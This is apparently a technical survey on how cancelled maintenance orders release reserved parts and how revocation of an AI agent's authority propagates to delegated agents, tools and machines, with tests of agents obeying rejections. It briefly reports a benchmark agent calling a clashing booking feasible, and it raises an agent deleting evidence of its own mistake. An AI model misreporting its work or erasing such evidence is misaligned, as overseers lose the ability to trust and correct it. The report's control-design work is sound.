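*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) deals with files that workstations copy from a central server. A lease gives its holder certain rights over something for a limited time. Before changing a file, the server must get approval from every leaseholder or wait for the leases to run out. A workstation that crashes and cannot give approval delays the others only until its lease expires. In their model, a 10-second lease on unshared files cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to 10% of the level without leases, and longer leases reduced it little further. Leases on spare parts would have to last minutes or hours, because people need time to respond.

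A working holder can renew its lease, so a running agent keeps the bearings and a crashed agent soon loses them. But renewal shows only that the agent is running. An agent still acting on the false vibration alarm would renew its lease until someone stopped it. Gray and Cheriton noticed a milder form of this problem, in which idle workstations renew their leases automatically and get in the way of others.

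Leases also depend on clocks. If the store's clock runs fast or the agent's runs slow, the store may give the bearings to another job while the agent still treats them as reserved. Gray and Cheriton therefore have the holder treat its lease as ending slightly early, to allow for message delays and clock error. A few seconds hardly matter to an 8-hour lease, but a technician who collects the bearings a minute late causes the same conflict, so the storekeeper has to check the expiry time at the counter.

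The server must also honour its leases after its own crash. Gray and Cheriton's simplest solution is for the server to record the longest term it has granted and delay all changes for that long after restarting. With 8-hour leases, this would block changes to the stock record for a whole shift, so a store's software should save every lease to disk instead. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes leases for laboratory instruments that AI agents operate, but its design is a specification that nobody has tested in practice.

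### Try-Confirm/Cancel

A tentative operation is a request that the caller must later confirm or cancel. The design-pattern site Enterprise Integration Patterns describes two versions, one in which the provider waits for an explicit cancellation and another in which the provider also cancels under a rule of its own, usually a time-out. The time-out version resembles a lease, except that the caller confirms once instead of renewing repeatedly.

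A tentative operation with a time-out expires unless someone confirms it, so the bearings would become available again even if the agent crashed and never resumed. A saga's completed step, by contrast, stays in effect until someone compensates it.

Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, turned this into a protocol for web services, known as Try-Confirm/Cancel (TCC). For the pump, the agent would ask the store to hold 2 bearings and the labour system to hold 4 hours. Each system would reply with a web address for its hold and an expiry time. If the engineer confirmed the fault, the agent would pass both addresses to a coordinator, a separate program that sends the confirmations. The coordinator can safely repeat a confirmation, so after a crash it resumes from its log.

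If the alarm was false, the agent would cancel both holds. Pardon and Pautasso call this a "courtesy", because a provider that never receives the cancellation will time out anyway. Providers don't have to support it. A cancellation that arrives releases the bearings sooner, but a lost message no longer blocks them indefinitely.

A reservation can fail if the confirmation arrives late. If the hold on the bearings has lapsed, the store returns a "not found" error. If every hold has lapsed, the whole job is cancelled and the outcome is consistent. But the labour system may confirm after the store has timed out, leaving the plant with a technician and no bearings. The coordinator then reports the conflict, with a log if possible, and a person has to resolve it. To make this less likely, the coordinator may decline to start confirming when a hold is close to expiry.

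Holds also have a downside for the provider. Enterprise Integration Patterns notes that callers who can cancel for free have a reason to hold early and often, so airlines charge for cancellations or discount firm bookings. An agent inside a plant faces no such charge, so a store may need to cap how many parts the agent can hold at once.

| Design | Who must act to free the bearings if the agent crashes |
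|---|---|
| Reservation with no expiry time | A planner, once somebody notices |
| Escrow, ordinary request | The database, by rolling back the transaction |
| Escrow, recoverable request | The restarted agent or a person, by aborting it |
| Lease | The store's software, at expiry |
| Tentative operation with no time-out | Whoever can send the cancellation |
| TCC, before confirmation | The store's software, at the time-out |
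| TCC, after confirmation | A person or another program, by compensating |

### How long a hold should last

A hold that expires too early can let another job take parts from a repair that someone was about to approve, while one that lasts too long blocks parts for a repair that nobody will approve. Suppose, for example, that approval times are exponential with mean m, so a request's chance of approval in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. The probability that approval comes after the expiry time T is e^(−T/m). If the agent crashes and abandons a hold on q parts, the hold blocks qT part-hours.

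With m = 2 hours and T = 8 hours, the probability that a hold lapses too early is e^(−4), or about 1.8%. An abandoned hold with q = 2 blocks 16 part-hours. If the planner's release arrives, the pump order blocks only 1⅓ part-hours (2 bearings for 40 minutes).

| Expiry time T | Holds that lapse too early | Part-hours blocked by an abandoned hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 37% | 4 |
| 4 hours | 14% | 8 |
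| 8 hours | 1.8% | 16 |
| 24 hours | 0.0006% | 48 |

The best T depends on costs. Let a be the share of holds that the agent abandons, L the cost of an early lapse, and b the cost of blocking one part for an hour. The part of the expected cost that depends on T is

(1 − a)L·e^(−T/m) + abqT

and it is lowest at

T = m·ln[(1 − a)L / (abqm)]

If the agent abandons 1 in 5 holds and an early lapse costs as much as 100 blocked part-hours, T = 2·ln(100), or about 9.2 hours. Doubling L adds only 1.4 hours, so a plant can work from rough estimates of its costs.

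Real approval times are not exponential, partly because approvers are not always at work. An 8-hour hold that starts at 4 p.m. lapses at midnight, perhaps before anyone has looked at it, so a plant without a night shift should count only working hours. A store could also combine a hold with a lease by requiring the agent to renew every 15 minutes, up to a total of 8 hours. If the agent crashed, the 2 bearings would then stay blocked for at most 15 minutes, while a slow approver would still have 8 hours. However, a network failure of more than 15 minutes would also end the hold.

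### The order of release

Pardon and Pautasso assume that the requests in a job have no particular order. In a repair the order matters, because the technician's visit is useless without the bearings. If the hold on the bearings lapses first, the technician may arrive to find no parts, whereas if the technician's booking lapses first, the bearings only stay blocked a little longer. The hold on the bearings should therefore expire later than the booking.

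When a planner cancels deliberately, she should release each resource only after everything that uses it has stopped. For the pump, that gives this order:

1. Block the order, so that nobody can book labour or issue parts against it.
2. Stand the technician down, and find out whether he has collected any bearings.
3. Release the bearings he has not collected, and have him return the rest.
4. Mark the order as cancelled.

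If the planner released the bearings before contacting the technician, the record could show 3 available while the technician was carrying 2 of them to the pump.

When to cancel a purchase depends on whether other work is waiting for it. No other work at the plant depends on the seal, so the planner should withdraw that request at once, before a buyer acts on it. But suppose the low stock figure prompted an order for 2 replacement bearings, and the postponed job is now waiting for them. Cancelling that order immediately would leave the job with no bearings promised to it, so the planner should first assign the released bearings to the job and then cancel the order.

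### When another job has relied on the reservation

Even a correct release can harm a job that counted on the reservation. For example, a planner may see that the pump will be out of service for its bearings and hire a contractor to replace the coupling during the same stoppage. Cancelling the bearing job also cancels the stoppage, and the plant may still have to pay the contractor. Escrow would not help, because it protects a reservation from other jobs, not from cancellation. TCC would not help either, because Pardon and Pautasso leave out isolation, which hides unfinished changes from other users.

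An agent can do similar harm by promising the same item twice. *OutfitterBench* (2026) tests agents on bookings at a simulated shop that rents out camping equipment. In one run, the agent accepted a booking for days 90–92 and then a second for days 89–92, although both needed the shop's only long-running lantern. It had looked up the first booking before accepting the second, but still described the second as feasible. It recognised the clash on day 88 and failed to renegotiate. The lantern went to the second customer, and the first customer's booking was cancelled with 40.50 in compensation.

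Looking up a booking doesn't reserve any stock. If the shop's software had calculated 1 − 1 = 0 lanterns for those days and enforced the result, it would have refused the later booking whatever the agent concluded. The software has to do this calculation for each date. In another *OutfitterBench* run, the agent saw that some sleeping bags would be ready on day 131, a day after the customer was due to collect them, but didn't change its plan. That booking also ended in a cancellation, with 10 in compensation.

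In a plant, the stock screen could at least show whether a reservation is firm or only a hold, and when the hold expires. The planner with the coupling job could then wait for confirmation or knowingly take the risk. If she also linked her job to the pump order, the software could warn her, or whoever was about to cancel the order. It could not do so if she had arranged the contractor by phone and recorded nothing.

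## Product documentation and defect reports: what happens to reserved parts when an order is cancelled

Commercial maintenance software rarely lets a planner block an order, call off the technician and release the reserved parts as separate steps. A single status change may do several of these at once, and which ones depends on the product and on how far the order has progressed.

### SAP: "do not execute" and "technically complete"

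A new maintenance order in SAP has the status "created". When a planner clears it for work, the status becomes "released", which refers to the order and not to its stock. According to SAP's *System Status for Orders*, written for an old version of the software, a created order may already have reservations, but until a planner releases the order, nobody can draw parts against them and materials planning ignores them.

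"Do not execute" is meant for orders that never started. SAP's *Issuing the System Status "Not Executed"* gives the example of an order that somebody entered twice or incorrectly. The software closes the order and puts a deletion flag on its reservation or purchase request, which takes the record out of use. Users could not reverse this until SAP (2021) added a function that returns the order to "created" and removes the flags. The function comes with Note 3012897 or with newer versions of the software, and the plant has to switch it on.

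The "do not execute" status would suit a false alarm, but it is probably no longer available for the pump order. The 2 bearings count against other jobs only after a planner or the agent has cleared the order for work, and in the public cloud edition the option is then greyed out. SAP's *Unavailability of 'Do not Execute' option while changing status of maintenance orders* describes this as standard behaviour. A plant could keep an agent's orders at "created" until an engineer confirms the fault. The planner could then still choose "do not execute", but another job could take the bearings in the meantime.

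Otherwise the planner has to use "technically complete", the status that normally marks a finished repair. SAP lists its effects on a maintenance order:

- The software clears all the order's reservations.
- It clears the outstanding capacity, meaning the labour and machine time that the plant has scheduled for the job.
- It flags the order's purchase requests for deletion.
- It closes the fault reports behind the order, unless the user opts out or some of their tasks are still open.

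SAP's *Technical Completion of a Production Order* recommends this status for stopping production orders early, so using it to cancel isn't a misuse. But a reviewer could later mistake the pump order for a completed repair, which "not executed" would have prevented. SAP also uses the date of technical completion to schedule the next planned maintenance job, so ending an unperformed lubrication job this way may push back the next one as if somebody had done the work.

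After technical completion, invoices can still add costs to the order, and a technician who never heard about the cancellation can still record hours against it unless the plant has defined a status that prevents this.

A planner can reverse technical completion, but only part of the earlier state returns. SAP's *Component Deletion Indicator After TECO* confirms that on production orders, the deletion marks on the components disappear at once. In the old version that SAP's *Canceling a Technical Completion* describes, however, someone has to reopen each fault report. The order's release date stays empty, according to SAP's *AUFK-IDAT1 Empty after Technical Completion cancelled in Maintenance Order*. SAP's *Phase and Sub Phase is not reverting back after cancelling TECO* reports that the phase also remains at "Completion" in one of the apps for changing orders. An agent that relied on the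 phase would treat a live order as finished. If another job has taken the bearings in the meantime, removing a deletion mark doesn't bring them back.

SAP also lets a planner lock an order. In the old version, locking cancels the capacity bookings and prevents buyers from turning the order's purchase requests into purchase orders, but the requests remain. Locking is close to the "block the order" step. A planner who doubted the vibration alarm could lock the pump order immediately and decide whether to cancel it after the engineer had looked at the sensor.

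### IBM Maximo: cancel before work starts, close afterwards

Maximo reserves planned parts when someone approves the work order, according to IBM's *Inventory Reservations*. Parts that the plant buys directly for a job get a purchase order but no reservation. A search for the pump order's reservations would therefore find the bearings but might miss the seal.

IBM states that a user can move an approved order back to "waiting for approval" and then to "cancelled" if nobody has reported actuals against it, meaning records of what the job actually used, such as hours and parts. Once an order has actuals, "cancelled" no longer appears in the list of choices. IBM doesn't give a reason, but the rule makes sense for accounting, since those hours and parts already have a cost and the plant needs a valid order to charge it to.

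If the technician has already recorded half an hour at the pump, the planner has to close the order instead of cancelling it. IBM's *Work order statuses* says that closing an order removes the reservations for unused items, but its entry for "cancelled" doesn't mention reservations. IBM does say that Maximo recreates reservations when someone approves an order again, which suggests that withdrawing the approval removed them, but an agent should check.

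Sources also disagree about when an order can be cancelled. Richardson, in *From the Maximo Support Desk*, lists "cancelled" as available only from "waiting for approval". In *Cancel WO at status other than WAPPR* (2021), a Maximo user, Herron, wrote on IBM's forum that approved orders without actuals can go straight to "cancelled", and the person who had asked confirmed this on IBM's demonstration site. Another user's tests, in *Rules for cancelling WOs* (2021), suggested that only approved labour of more than zero hours prevents cancellation. Plants can also restrict who may choose which status. An agent should therefore check which statuses are currently available in the plant's own system, and not rely on a manual.

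A cancelled Maximo order can't change status again, so if the bearing later proved faulty, the planner would need a new order. According to IBM, Maximo also leaves out cancelled and closed orders when a storekeeper looks up issued items to return to stock, unless the plant uses its own names for those statuses. The technician should therefore return any bearing he has collected before the planner closes the order.

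Many work orders come from a preventive maintenance schedule, which generates a job at set dates or meter readings. When a user cancels one of these orders, a Maximo prompt quoted in IBM's *Error after canceling PM-generated Work Orders* offers to "reinstate" the schedule. Customers have reported problems with both answers. On IBM's site for product suggestions, one customer described a client that was cancelling thousands of orders in bulk. Answering "yes" blocked the cancellation of any order that wasn't the latest from its schedule, and only 1 of the 10 orders in the customer's sample was the latest. Answering "no" let the cancellation go through.

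But answering "no" can stop future maintenance. *Fix onComp PMs that you did not revert* (2026), a customer request submitted to IBM in March 2026, describes the problem for schedules that count from the completion of the last job. After a "no", Maximo continues to treat the cancelled order as open and never generates another. IBM had the request under review. A person or an agent who cleared a long list by always answering "no" could end the inspections of some machines without anyone noticing, which could do far more damage than 2 blocked bearings. The prompt wouldn't appear for the pump order, because that order came from an alarm.

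### Oracle, Dynamics 365 and smaller products

Oracle's *How You Update Work Order Status* is more permissive. It sets no condition about recorded labour or parts for cancelling a maintenance order that is cleared for work, and it lets a planner reactivate the order later. If an outside supplier was to do some of the work, the software tries to cancel the purchasing documents and, if that fails, reports an exception that an agent could act on. Oracle states this rule only for supplier operations, so a planner shouldn't count on it for a part such as the seal.

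Oracle's inventory software holds the reservations for maintenance orders. Users can undo them by hand, and programs can read and delete them through a web interface, according to Oracle's *Overview of Reservation of Materials for Maintenance Work Orders*. Oracle's *How You Reserve Materials for Maintenance Work Orders* says that nobody can delete a reservation that still has an open pick, an instruction to fetch the part from its shelf. The list for looking up reservations by order number shows only orders that are waiting for clearance or cleared for work, so a cancelled order no longer appears there.

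In Oracle's manufacturing software, a reservation can name a particular storeroom. If the worker takes the part from a different one, the reservation remains, according to Oracle's *How You Manage Reservations for Work Order Materials in Manufacturing*.

Dynamics 365 doesn't let users cancel a sales order while warehouse work depends on the order's reservations, even if that work is closed. Warehouse work is a set of instructions to fetch and move items. The user must first reverse the work, then delete the load, then cancel the order. Reversing the work makes the software create a new movement to put the items back. Microsoft's *The quantity can't be reduced when a sales order is canceled* gives a longer version of this procedure, with about 20 clicks. The restriction slows users down, but it enforces the reverse order that a saga requires.

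StephS, a customer of IFS, another vendor of business software, reported a related problem in *Cancelled order line with unreported pick list*. She had managed to cancel an order line while its pick list was still open. The parts stayed reserved, and she then couldn't cancel the pick list because the line was already cancelled.

Infor LN comes closest to complete compensation. According to Infor's *To cancel maintenance sales orders*, cancelling such an order also cancels the materials set aside for it, and the software creates return deliveries for items that have already left the store. In another Infor product, SX.e, however, a user who cancels a sales order must also cancel the linked work order by hand, or the work order's components stay reserved, according to Infor's *Deleting or canceling work orders*.

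### Reservations that outlive their orders

The most complete defect report, IBM (2015), concerns Maximo 7.5. A customer had set the software to clear reservations when a work order reached "complete". In a test, the customer reserved one part through the work order's plan and another through a desktop requisition, a separate request form that referred to the same order. Completing the order cleared the first reservation but not the second. An agent with several tools could easily create the same mix of reservations, for example by planning the bearings with one tool and requesting a forgotten gasket with another.

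IBM's *Option clear material reservation when WO status changes = to completed* reports a simpler failure in version 7.6.1, where the clearing option doesn't work and Maximo keeps the reservation. IBM's *Maximo creates reservations when trying to approve work order* reports that the same version may create reservations even though the attempt to approve the order returns an error. An agent would normally take the error to mean that nothing had happened, whereas after a lost acknowledgement it would know that it had received no answer. It also has no approved order to cancel.

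SAP describes reservations that still exist after an order is technically complete, closed or marked "do not execute". Its *Deletion indicator empty in reservation or purchase requisition of EAM order* reports a related fault, in which a closed order's reservation or purchase requisition has no deletion flag.

Oracle's *Sales Order is Cancelled and Reservation is Not Available For Deletion* describes a user who cancelled a sales order line while the software was reserving its stock. The line showed as cancelled, but the stock stayed reserved and the process behind the order remained at "Pending Cancellation". Oracle's *Why On hand of Item is Showing On hand 1* reports that when another user cancelled a line during picking, the record showed 1 item on hand and 0 available.

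Oracle's software leaves other reservations in place by design. If a user cancels a sales order before it has gone to the warehouse, the software doesn't delete reservations that someone made by hand. Oracle's *Purge Excess Inventory Reservations* describes a clean-up program for them, which a company can schedule monthly. Two bearings reserved just after one monthly run could stay blocked for 30 days, a total of 1,440 part-hours. The program covers only sales and transfer orders, so it would miss bearings reserved for a maintenance job.

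One customer wrote on Oracle's forum, in *Sales order cancelled but reservation is not cancelled*, that Oracle had advised against scheduling the clean-up, advice that contradicts the documentation. The customer also asked how a business was supposed to notice stuck reservations, since users couldn't track them by hand.

In Dynamics 365, administrators can cancel warehouse work that is stuck after a worker has picked up the items. Microsoft acknowledges in *Cancel warehouse work for exception handling* that the items may then stay reserved at the worker's location, so that nobody can move them back to their shelf. The remedy is to give the worker extra permissions and, if that fails, to cancel the work again. Repeating a well-designed release changes nothing, so an agent built on that assumption would not try a second cancellation. In worse cases, Microsoft suggests database commands, including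 a script that deletes stock transactions. A plant shouldn't let an agent run such a script, because the agent could delete the evidence of its own mistake.

An SAP training course states that technically completing an order sets the deletion flag only on purchase requests that have no purchase order yet, but SAP's *The Deletion Flag is set for Purchase Requisitions when a Maintenance Order is TECO* states that it flags all of them. SAP files that article under "How To" and not under "Problem", which suggests that the behaviour is intended. A planner who sees the flag could conclude that the seal isn't coming when a buyer has already ordered it. SAP's *Component set for deletion but related purchase requisition remains active* states that some or all of a completed order's requests may instead stay active, and a buyer could still order from them. IBM's *POs with Received and Returned Items/Services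 Cannot be Canceled* notes that nobody can cancel a purchase order in Maximo once the plant has received the items, even if it has since sent them back.

| What is left over or blocked | Product and version | How the vendor classes it | Published remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation from a separate requisition | Maximo 7.5 | Program error | Base Services 7.5.0.9 |
| Reservation kept despite the clearing option | Maximo 7.6.1 | Problem | For logged-in customers only |
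| Reservation after a failed approval | Maximo 7.6.1 | Not stated | For logged-in customers only |
| Reservation after completion or "do not execute" | SAP ERP and S/4HANA on-premise, all versions | Problem | For logged-in customers only |
| Deletion flag on a request that already has a purchase order | SAP ERP and S/4HANA, all versions | "How To" article | For logged-in customers only |
| Stock reserved for a cancelled order line | Oracle Fusion Inventory, from 11.13.20.04.0 | Not stated | For logged-in customers only |
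| Manual reservation on a cancelled sales order | Oracle Fusion | Intended | Delete by hand or run the clean-up |
| Order that users can't cancel before reversing the work | Dynamics 365 | Intended | Reverse the work first |
| Stock reserved at the worker's location | Dynamics 365 | Support article | Move it by hand, or cancel again |

Reports like these show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. "All versions" in an SAP article means that the article applies to every version of the product, not that every installation has the fault. The number of reports doesn't show how common the failure is either, because a stranded reservation produces no error message, and many plants may have some without knowing. Several of the Oracle and Microsoft reports concern sales orders, which use the same stock record as maintenance but follow different rules.

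None of these reports involves an AI agent, and almost all the users in them are people working at a screen. The closest case appears in a log from August 2025 on IBM's suggestions site. A customer's program, which was ordinary software, reserved one item through IBM's inventory service. A person later cancelled the pick, but the reservation stayed active. The fault may lie in IBM's service or in the customer's program.

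### What to check after cancelling the pump order

An agent that receives the reply "cancelled" has learned only the status of the work order. To find out whether anything is left over, it has to read the other records:

1. **Before cancelling**, save the numbers of the work order, the reservation, the technician's booking and the seal request, because the order may drop out of search lists afterwards. If the technician has collected a bearing, have him return it while the order is still open.
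2. **The order.** Read its status back from the system. If the cancellation is still pending, wait and read it again. If the software refuses to cancel, look for recorded hours or parts, and ask the planner whether to close the order instead.
3. **The bearings.** Search for every reservation that refers to the order, including any from a separate request form. None should still claim stock. The available figure should be 3 again, but that isn't sufficient proof, because a delivery of 2 bearings in the meantime would also bring it to 3 with the agent's reservation still in place.
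4. **The warehouse.** Look for open picks, unfinished warehouse work and parts that a worker is still carrying.
5. **The technician.** Confirm that his 4 hours are free and that somebody has told him.
6. **The seal.** Look up the purchase request, then search separately for a purchase order. If a buyer has already placed one, refer it to the planner.
7. **The pump.** Read the speed from the controller. If it is still 80% and nobody else has set it since, return it to 100%.

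If an order came from a maintenance schedule, the agent would also need to confirm that the schedule still has a next due date.

Some reservations the search finds may be harmless. SAP creates a dummy reservation even when a user has set a part to "never" reserve, and SAP confirms that materials planning ignores it. An agent that counted every reservation would report stranded stock where there was none.

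If a real reservation remains and the agent has permission, it can delete the reservation by its number and then read the record again. If the reservation is still there, the agent should stop trying and give the number to the storekeeper. A single check right after the cancellation may also be too early, because Oracle's automatic reservations run as a background process, and one that the agent requested just before the cancellation might appear just after it. A second check an hour later would probably catch it, and in a store that reorders parts every night, that would still be soon enough to prevent an unnecessary purchase.

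## Specifications and tests of revocation: whether a stop reaches an action already under way

Checking the records after a cancellation works only if the agent has stopped adding to them. Suppose the manager in the pump example decides to stop the agent itself. Her order has to reach the software that checks the agent's permissions, then any other agents working on its behalf, and perhaps a machine already carrying out a command. It can arrive late at any of these points, and some machines can't stop partway through a task.

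### Authority that passes from one agent to another

A maintenance agent may hand part of a job to another agent, such as one that handles purchasing. The purchasing agent then acts on authority from the maintenance agent, which got its own from a person. Revoking the maintenance agent's permission is not enough if the purchasing agent can still use the permission it received.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture in which each delegation has its own record. The record specifies both agents, the allowed and forbidden actions, a budget, an expiry time, and the channel through which a revocation would arrive. In their sample record, the permission lasts 5 minutes and lets an agent read and summarise a case but not change it. A delegated permission can't be wider or last longer than the one it came from, unless the agent also has authority from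 elsewhere.

Their sequence for a revocation has six steps:

1. The source of the authority revokes the original permission.
2. The control software marks every permission derived from it as invalid and alerts the programs that run the agents.
3. Those programs start no new work. They cancel or contain actions in progress, depending on the kind of effect, and report any agents they can't reach.
4. Outside credentials and leases end too, where the outside system supports this.
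5. The audit record shows the time, how long the revocation took to spread, which actions finished first and what exposure remains.
6. If the revocation took longer than the declared limit, people handle it as an incident.

An action already under way would stop at step 3, "cancel or contain", if it stops at all. Whoever connects each machine must work out how to carry out that step, which is the hard part. Sharma and Shah present no large-scale tests, and they list consistent revocation across organisations as an open problem.

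*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a more specific mechanism, a proxy program that sits between an agent and its tools and passes on only permitted calls. The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. The permission is a "mandate", a file that a person or organisation signs digitally. It lists the tools the agent may use, limits on their inputs, a period of validity and, optionally, a quota. It also states whether each kind of call runs automatically, needs a person's confirmation or is forbidden. For the pump, a mandate could let the agent open work orders by itself, require confirmation for purchases, and restrict the speed to between 80% and 100%.

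An agent can issue a sub-mandate to another agent only if the original mandate allows it, and the sub-mandate must be narrower than the original. A purchase that needs confirmation can't become automatic further down the chain. For each call, the proxy verifies every signature in the chain.

A revocation is also a signed file, which goes out to every proxy. If a proxy's copy of the revocation list is older than a set limit, the proxy refuses calls until it gets a newer one. This protects the plant if a revocation gets lost. Racioppi doesn't suggest a figure for the limit. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi has published a test plan but no results. Even when finished, the proxy can only refuse calls that haven't yet passed through it.

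### How many actions get through

The number of actions that an agent can still take after someone revokes its authority has a simple upper bound:

actions = write rate × propagation delay

The write rate is the highest rate at which the agent can change records or send commands. The propagation delay is the time from the person's order until the tools start refusing the agent's calls. An agent that makes 12 writes a minute can complete 6 more during a 30-second delay.

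The average rate isn't enough for this calculation, because agents often send calls in bursts. To get a reliable bound, a plant has to enforce a maximum rate at the proxy or the tool. A quota can lower the bound further. An agent limited to one purchase request per shift can't place a second during the delay, whatever its rate.

At 12 writes a minute, the agent in the pump example would change the speed, its fifth write, 20 seconds after opening the work order. If the manager revoked its authority as soon as the order appeared and the revocation took 30 seconds, the agent would finish the job first. The revocation would still prevent it from opening the same order again at the next alarm.

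The bound also shows how an expiry time or a limit on the age of the revocation list would help if the revocation never arrived:

| What ends the agent's authority | Longest delay | Actions at 12 writes a minute |
|---|---|---|
| A fast revocation message | 5 seconds | 1 |
| A slower one | 30 seconds | 6 |
| Mandato's age limit, if set to 1 minute | 1 minute | 12 |
| Expiry of a 5-minute permission | 5 minutes | 60 |

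Delegation increases the number of actions agents can complete before a revocation reaches them. Suppose three agents in a chain each make 12 writes a minute, and a revocation reaches the first after 10 seconds, the second after 20 and the third after 30. In that time they can complete 2, 4 and 6 writes, or 12 altogether. If the control software instead alerts all three directly within 10 seconds, as the AOS sequence would allow, the total falls to 6.

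The bound limits the number of actions but does not measure the harm they do. Six edits to a work order's description matter less than one order for an expensive part. The bound also excludes whatever a machine does with a command it has already received.

### Commands that a machine has already received

VDA 5050 is an interface through which one control program, called fleet control, directs mobile robots from different manufacturers. The German automotive association VDA develops it with the engineering association VDMA. According to VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), an order gives the robot a route as a series of points called nodes. A robot that loses its connection keeps the order and continues to the last node fleet control has released.

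A stop command sent during the outage may therefore have no effect. If a robot has 40 metres of released route ahead of it and travels at 1 metre per second, it can drive on for 40 seconds after the connection fails. Releasing 10 metres at a time would cut this to 10 seconds, but the robot would also stop during normal work whenever the next release was late.

Even a working connection doesn't guarantee that a command from fleet control reaches the robot. VDA specifies "best effort" delivery for orders and for commands that a robot should carry out at once, so the network sends each message without confirming receipt. Fleet control has to check the robot's status reports for the result, and these are also sent on a best-effort basis. VDA warns against treating the interface as a safety standard, so a plant still needs separate protection for people near the robots.

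The command for cancelling a transport job is "cancelOrder". Version 3.0, which VDA (2026) announced in April 2026, keeps the command. Under version 2, which many existing robots use, a robot that receives it stops on the spot or at the next node, depending on what it can do. It cancels actions that haven't started and reports them as failed. If it is doing something it can't interrupt, such as lowering a pallet, it finishes and reports the true outcome. The cancellation has the status "running" until all movement and actions have ended, and then "finished". If the robot has no order to cancel, it reports that.

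An agent that cancelled a robot's job would therefore have to wait for "finished" before treating the job as over. Even then, the robot may be standing in an aisle with the pump's bearings on board, and someone has to send it a new order to take them back.

Version 3.0 also adds zones for robots that plan their own routes. VDA explains that in some of these zones, fleet control must explicitly authorise the robot. If a robot has not yet entered, withholding authorisation may keep it out more dependably than sending a stop, because the robot would keep waiting if a message were lost.

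IEC 61850, the standard for communication in electrical substations, lets a control program cancel a command before any equipment moves. Under its "select-before-operate" procedure, the program first selects a device, such as a circuit breaker. The device checks whether it can accept the command and, if so, reserves itself for that program for a limited time. The program then sends either "operate" or "cancel". If it sends neither in that time, the selection expires.

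A cancel between the two steps leaves the breaker where it was. After "operate", the breaker normally completes its movement within a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to intervene. The operator then has to send the opposite command to reverse the result. In the standard's "enhanced security" modes, the device also reports whether the equipment reached the requested position and, if not, why. A plant could do the same for the pump by having the agent select the new speed and an engineer send the "operate" command.

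Production machines need more than one kind of stop, because the fastest stop isn't always the least harmful. PackML is a common set of states and commands for packaging machines, based on the ISA-88 standard for batch production. Its "Hold" command brings the machine to a controlled standstill from which it can resume the same run. "Stop" is also controlled, but it ends the run, and the operator has to reset and restart the machine. "Abort" stops the machine as fast as is safe, and someone must clear the fault before resetting the machine.

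PackML gives each transition its own state. A machine that has accepted a stop reports "Stopping" while it slows down and "Stopped" once it is at rest, so a person or agent can tell whether it has received the command and whether it has finished stopping. The choice between a controlled stop and an abort depends on the process. Stopping a large pump abruptly can send a pressure surge through the pipes, so a controlled stop may do less damage, even though the pump moves more liquid before it stops.

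An emergency stop may reach very little, as work in a University of Toronto laboratory shows. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. The agent chose which of 28 small reaction wells to measure next, submitted the job and interpreted the result. Each measurement began with an injection from one well. The agent's longest stretch without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted jobs for 13 wells.

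The researchers could switch off the agent's permission to run experiments. This took effect before the agent's next action that would change anything. A "Stop" button cancelled the agent's current turn. The emergency stop ("E-STOP") withdrew the agent's authority, blocked new submissions and kept finished measurements from waking the agent until a person released the stop. None of these controls interrupted an injection that the instrument had already started.

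Letting the injection finish is sensible here, since the instrument has already drawn the sample and an interruption could waste it. The name E-STOP is still misleading, because someone who presses an emergency stop probably expects the machine to stop. The instrument's queue can also hold 20 runs. Liu and colleagues say that the E-STOP refuses further submissions but do not say that it empties the queue, so whoever presses it should check what is waiting. A full queue would take 5 hours at the 15 minutes per run used in their simulator.

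During the real experiments, the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to inject a sample before a researcher gave permission. Nobody used the E-STOP or the Stop button, so the experiments don't show whether either works on the real instrument. They did reveal a gap in the approval process, because the interface had no way to amend the approved plan. When a researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30, the change went directly into the database.

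| Command | What happens to an action in progress | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| VDA 5050 "cancelOrder" (version 2) | The robot stops where it can and finishes anything it can't interrupt | "Running", then "finished" when everything has ended |
| IEC 61850 "cancel", before "operate" | Nothing has moved, and the selection ends | A reply to the cancel request |
| IEC 61850 "cancel", after "operate" | Normally too late for a circuit breaker | In enhanced modes, whether it reached its position |
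| PackML "hold" | Controlled standstill, and the run can resume | "Holding", then "Held" |
| PackML "stop" | Controlled standstill, and the run ends | "Stopping", then "Stopped" |
| PackML "abort" | Fastest safe standstill | "Aborting", then "Aborted" |
| The laboratory's E-STOP | The injection finishes | An error for each new request |

None of these commands replaces the compensation that sets the pump back to 100%.

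### Tests of whether agents obey a rejection

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested what happens between a person's decision and its effect. They gave three models 100 situations each in a simulated online shop, where the agent had proposed an action such as cancelling an order or changing an address. They ran each situation twice from the same starting point, once approving the proposal and once rejecting it. They judged outcomes by changes in the shop's records, not by what the model claimed to have done.

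| Model | Approved work completed | Rejected work carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The models completed 293 of 300 approved tasks and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. Zero failures in 100 cases per model is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%. Measuring both approved and rejected tasks matters because an agent that never acted would also have a perfect record on rejections.

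The approvals matter here because some of them were for cancellations. In one failed case, the person had approved two cancellations, and GPT-6.1-Sol carried out the first but asked again about the second. In the pump example, an agent with the same fault might release the bearings and then ask again about the seal while a buyer was placing the order. Another unfinished case was not a mistake, because the model had found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm it.

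The frameworks that run the models caused more serious failures. Deng and colleagues gave Google's Agent Development Kit three tasks, each with two proposed cancellations. When a person approved both in one reply, the framework carried out only one, in all three tasks and with all three models. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately. If a planner approves several corrections with one click, a framework could therefore skip some of them without the planner knowing.

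CrewAI, another framework, lost approved actions after a pause. It recorded the person's approval but didn't always put the approved step back on its schedule, so 336 of 672 approved actions never happened. None of the 672 rejected actions ran. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions went through. The runs reused the same 42 proposals many times, so the 50% failure rate applies to these tests and not to CrewAI in general.

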